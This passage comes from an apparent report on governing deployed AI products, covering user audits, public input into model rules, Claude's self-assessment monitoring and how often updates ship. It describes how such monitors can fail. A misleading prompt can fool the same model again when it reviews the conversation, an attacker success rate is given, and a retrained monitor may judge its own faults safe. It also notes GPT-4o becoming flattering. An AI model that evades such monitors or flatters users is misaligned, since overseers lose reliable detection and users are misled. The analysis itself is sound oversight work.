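Real projects have combined parts of this cycle. In a user-led audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour and report it to people who can fix it. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, built a website for such audits and had 45 students test Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from text. After a ten-minute introduction, each student tested the model for 40 minutes. They filed 164 reports in total, or about one per student for every 11 minutes of testing.

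Three-quarters of the reports compared the results of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the pictures of Pakistani people until they appeared beside pictures of Indian people, which were clearly better in quality. The medicine company could likewise show its panel an old and a new reminder conversation side by side.

Ten industry practitioners thought the reports would help them reduce harm, though their opinion is weaker evidence than a repaired model would be. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags the students used for affected groups, and none of the students combined disability with education. An audit by healthy volunteers could similarly overlook memory loss.

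Deng and colleagues recruited 84 crowdworkers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the checkers understood why the reporter considered an image harmful. In a few cases, every member of the research team understood a report that most checkers didn't. The team suspects that the people who wrote these reports belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. A company that kept only the reports most people agreed with would lose such warnings. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) also cautions that crowdwork platforms, which companies often use for audits, may not give the most productive results.

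The website also had a box that people could tick if the problem they were reporting was relevant to their own identity. One practitioner said this would add weight to a report without the company having to collect detailed personal data.

In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students used ChatGPT as they normally would for two weeks and submitted conversations through a browser extension, along with what they had wanted, how it had gone and a rating. The 194 usable reports averaged 4.19 out of 5, but in 45 of them (23%) the student had not got what they needed. One student rated a long exchange 4 out of 5 while noting that about a tenth of it was inaccurate.

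Conversations with follow-up prompts failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% for those with a single prompt. A product that treated long conversations as a sign of interest would therefore often reward failure. The figures show how much a rating can leave out, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT fails, because the students chose which conversations to submit.

Participants entered a raffle for six $50 gift cards, or about $1.50 for each of the 206 reports submitted. The analysis took more work because two researchers each read and classified every usable conversation. The extension required no account, and students could delete their reports at any time.

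### Public input into a model's rules

Audits find faults in what a product already does. Some companies have also asked the public what their models should do. One way to use this public input is constitutional AI, in which a model evaluates responses against a written list of principles and training favours the responses that follow them.

Anthropic produced such a list by holding a vote among about 1,000 American adults. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the list has 75 clauses, and the voters were broadly representative in age, gender, income and region. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that a model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes that model's performance as equal or even superior to the other's.

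*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process gives no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views. It suggests treating the choice of principles as an election with several winners, for which voting theorists have worked out rules. This could matter a great deal to small groups. If 2% of voters want a limit on repeated reminders and nobody else cares, a list of the 75 most popular principles would leave that principle out. A proportional rule could include it, because one place in 75 corresponds to 1.3% of voters.

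OpenAI tried something similar with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review model behaviour on questions of values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants largely agreed with the document, and that where they didn't, the company adopted some changes and left out others for practical reasons. Participants had to read English, so the exercise missed many people who use the models in other languages.

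In both cases the company kept the final decision. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes that the industry has explored democratic input without meaningfully adopting it. It also mentions that public opinion shifts often, which is a particular problem for a product that will follow the results for years.

*Living constitutions* (2026) addresses that difficulty with a procedure for repeatedly drafting, testing, criticising and revising the rules for national AI models. In its robustness tests, the rules stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as people of good faith held 75% of the seats on the deciding committee. Filling the seats that way would be the hard part, because people who act in bad faith rarely admit it.

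### A model that checks its own conversations

A company also needs to find out when a product breaks its rules in use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has had Claude check its own conversations since June 2026. After each response, the software adds a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then records whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, whether it refused, how urgently a person should review the case, and a one-sentence reason.

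Business Today explains that users don't see the assessment and that it doesn't block anything, but Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for investigation. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger and more expensive classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%.

The check needs little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. According to ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site, it adds less than 2% to computing costs, while Anthropic's earlier safeguards added up to 24%. In August the check flagged more than 100,000 cases of material related to child abuse from a single customer, and Anthropic notified the authorities.

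A false-positive rate of 1% produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the check would flag 780 harmful conversations and about 9,990 harmless ones in every million, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. At three conversations per user per day, the medicine assistant would generate about 12,000 false flags daily. Its staff could read only the most urgent flagged conversations and would have to rely on comparing flag rates between versions.

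O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that misled the model once may mislead it again when it reviews the conversation. There is some evidence for this concern. ABP Live reports that attackers succeeded 54% of the time in an internal cybersecurity test where self-assessment was the only safeguard. Anthropic still uses separate systems that block harmful requests as they arrive.

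Self-assessment would need changes before it could protect the users of a learning product. Anthropic built it to catch people who misuse Claude, whereas the medicine assistant harms someone who has done nothing wrong. Retraining would also change the monitor along with the product, so a version that had learned to nag might classify nagging as safe. The company could have the first release check every later version, but that would take more computation because the first release would have to process each conversation from the beginning. A transcript also wouldn't show whether someone took a second tablet. *Science of Safe AI* notes that live monitors in general rarely have access to the correct answer while a system is running.

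Monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that left so little trace that staff had to search the raw transcripts for harm. Claude later flagged 1,197 of the chats as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests, and staff who read the remaining 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. A company could find such a gap sooner by sending the monitor a known harmful example every day and checking that it raises an alarm.

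### Monthly meetings and five-hour updates

The medicine company retrains monthly, so its panel can discuss every version. A product that updated every five hours, as Cursor's sometimes has, would go through 144 versions in a 30-day month. A panel reviewing them in one three-hour meeting would have 75 seconds for each. Outside auditors would struggle too. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) notes that audits of online platforms can be hard to reproduce and that their results may be valid only briefly.

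Slowing the updates down is the simplest remedy. It helps measurement as much as it helps the panel, because nobody can learn the monthly rate of double doses from a version that lasted five hours. But known faults remain longer, and the model trains on older reactions. That matters little for medicine reminders, since people's daily routines change slowly, but it could be a real loss for a programming assistant. Slower retraining also doesn't prevent problems from stored memory, where a bad note can affect the next conversation.

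A panel can instead review the rules on what the product may learn, from which signals, and within what limits. These rules change much less often than versions do, and they can cover memory as well as retraining. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly describes the Spec as a document that evolves through a process for changing individual rules. But good rules don't guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI was already rewarding GPT-4o for following its published rules when the April 2025 update made it flattering. A panel that reads only rules will also miss surprises like the repeated reminders, so at each meeting it should see a sample of recent conversations, including some from the groups it has asked the company to watch.

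Automatic stops work between meetings. Software compares each version with the limits and restores an earlier one if the new version exceeds them. This is the only remedy fast enough for updates every few hours, but it detects only the harms that someone has chosen to measure. It also raises false alarms. If each of 144 versions had a 5% chance of triggering one, the company would have about seven a month, and its engineers might begin to ignore them. Stricter thresholds would reduce the number, but detecting real harm would then take more users or more time.

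A stop must also leave the product in a safe state. If the medicine assistant stopped sending messages, people would miss doses, so it should return to plain reminders at the prescribed times.

For the medicine assistant, slow updates are the best main protection, with automatic stops for harm that appears during a trial. A programming assistant benefits more from fast updates, and its users can reject a bad edit, so reviewing the rules and automatically stopping bad versions may be enough for most of its work. In either case, the company should decide in advance who may restart an update after a stop. If the product team can restart it within the hour, the panel may not learn of the fault until its next meeting, and a fast-moving product could be more than a hundred versions ahead by then.
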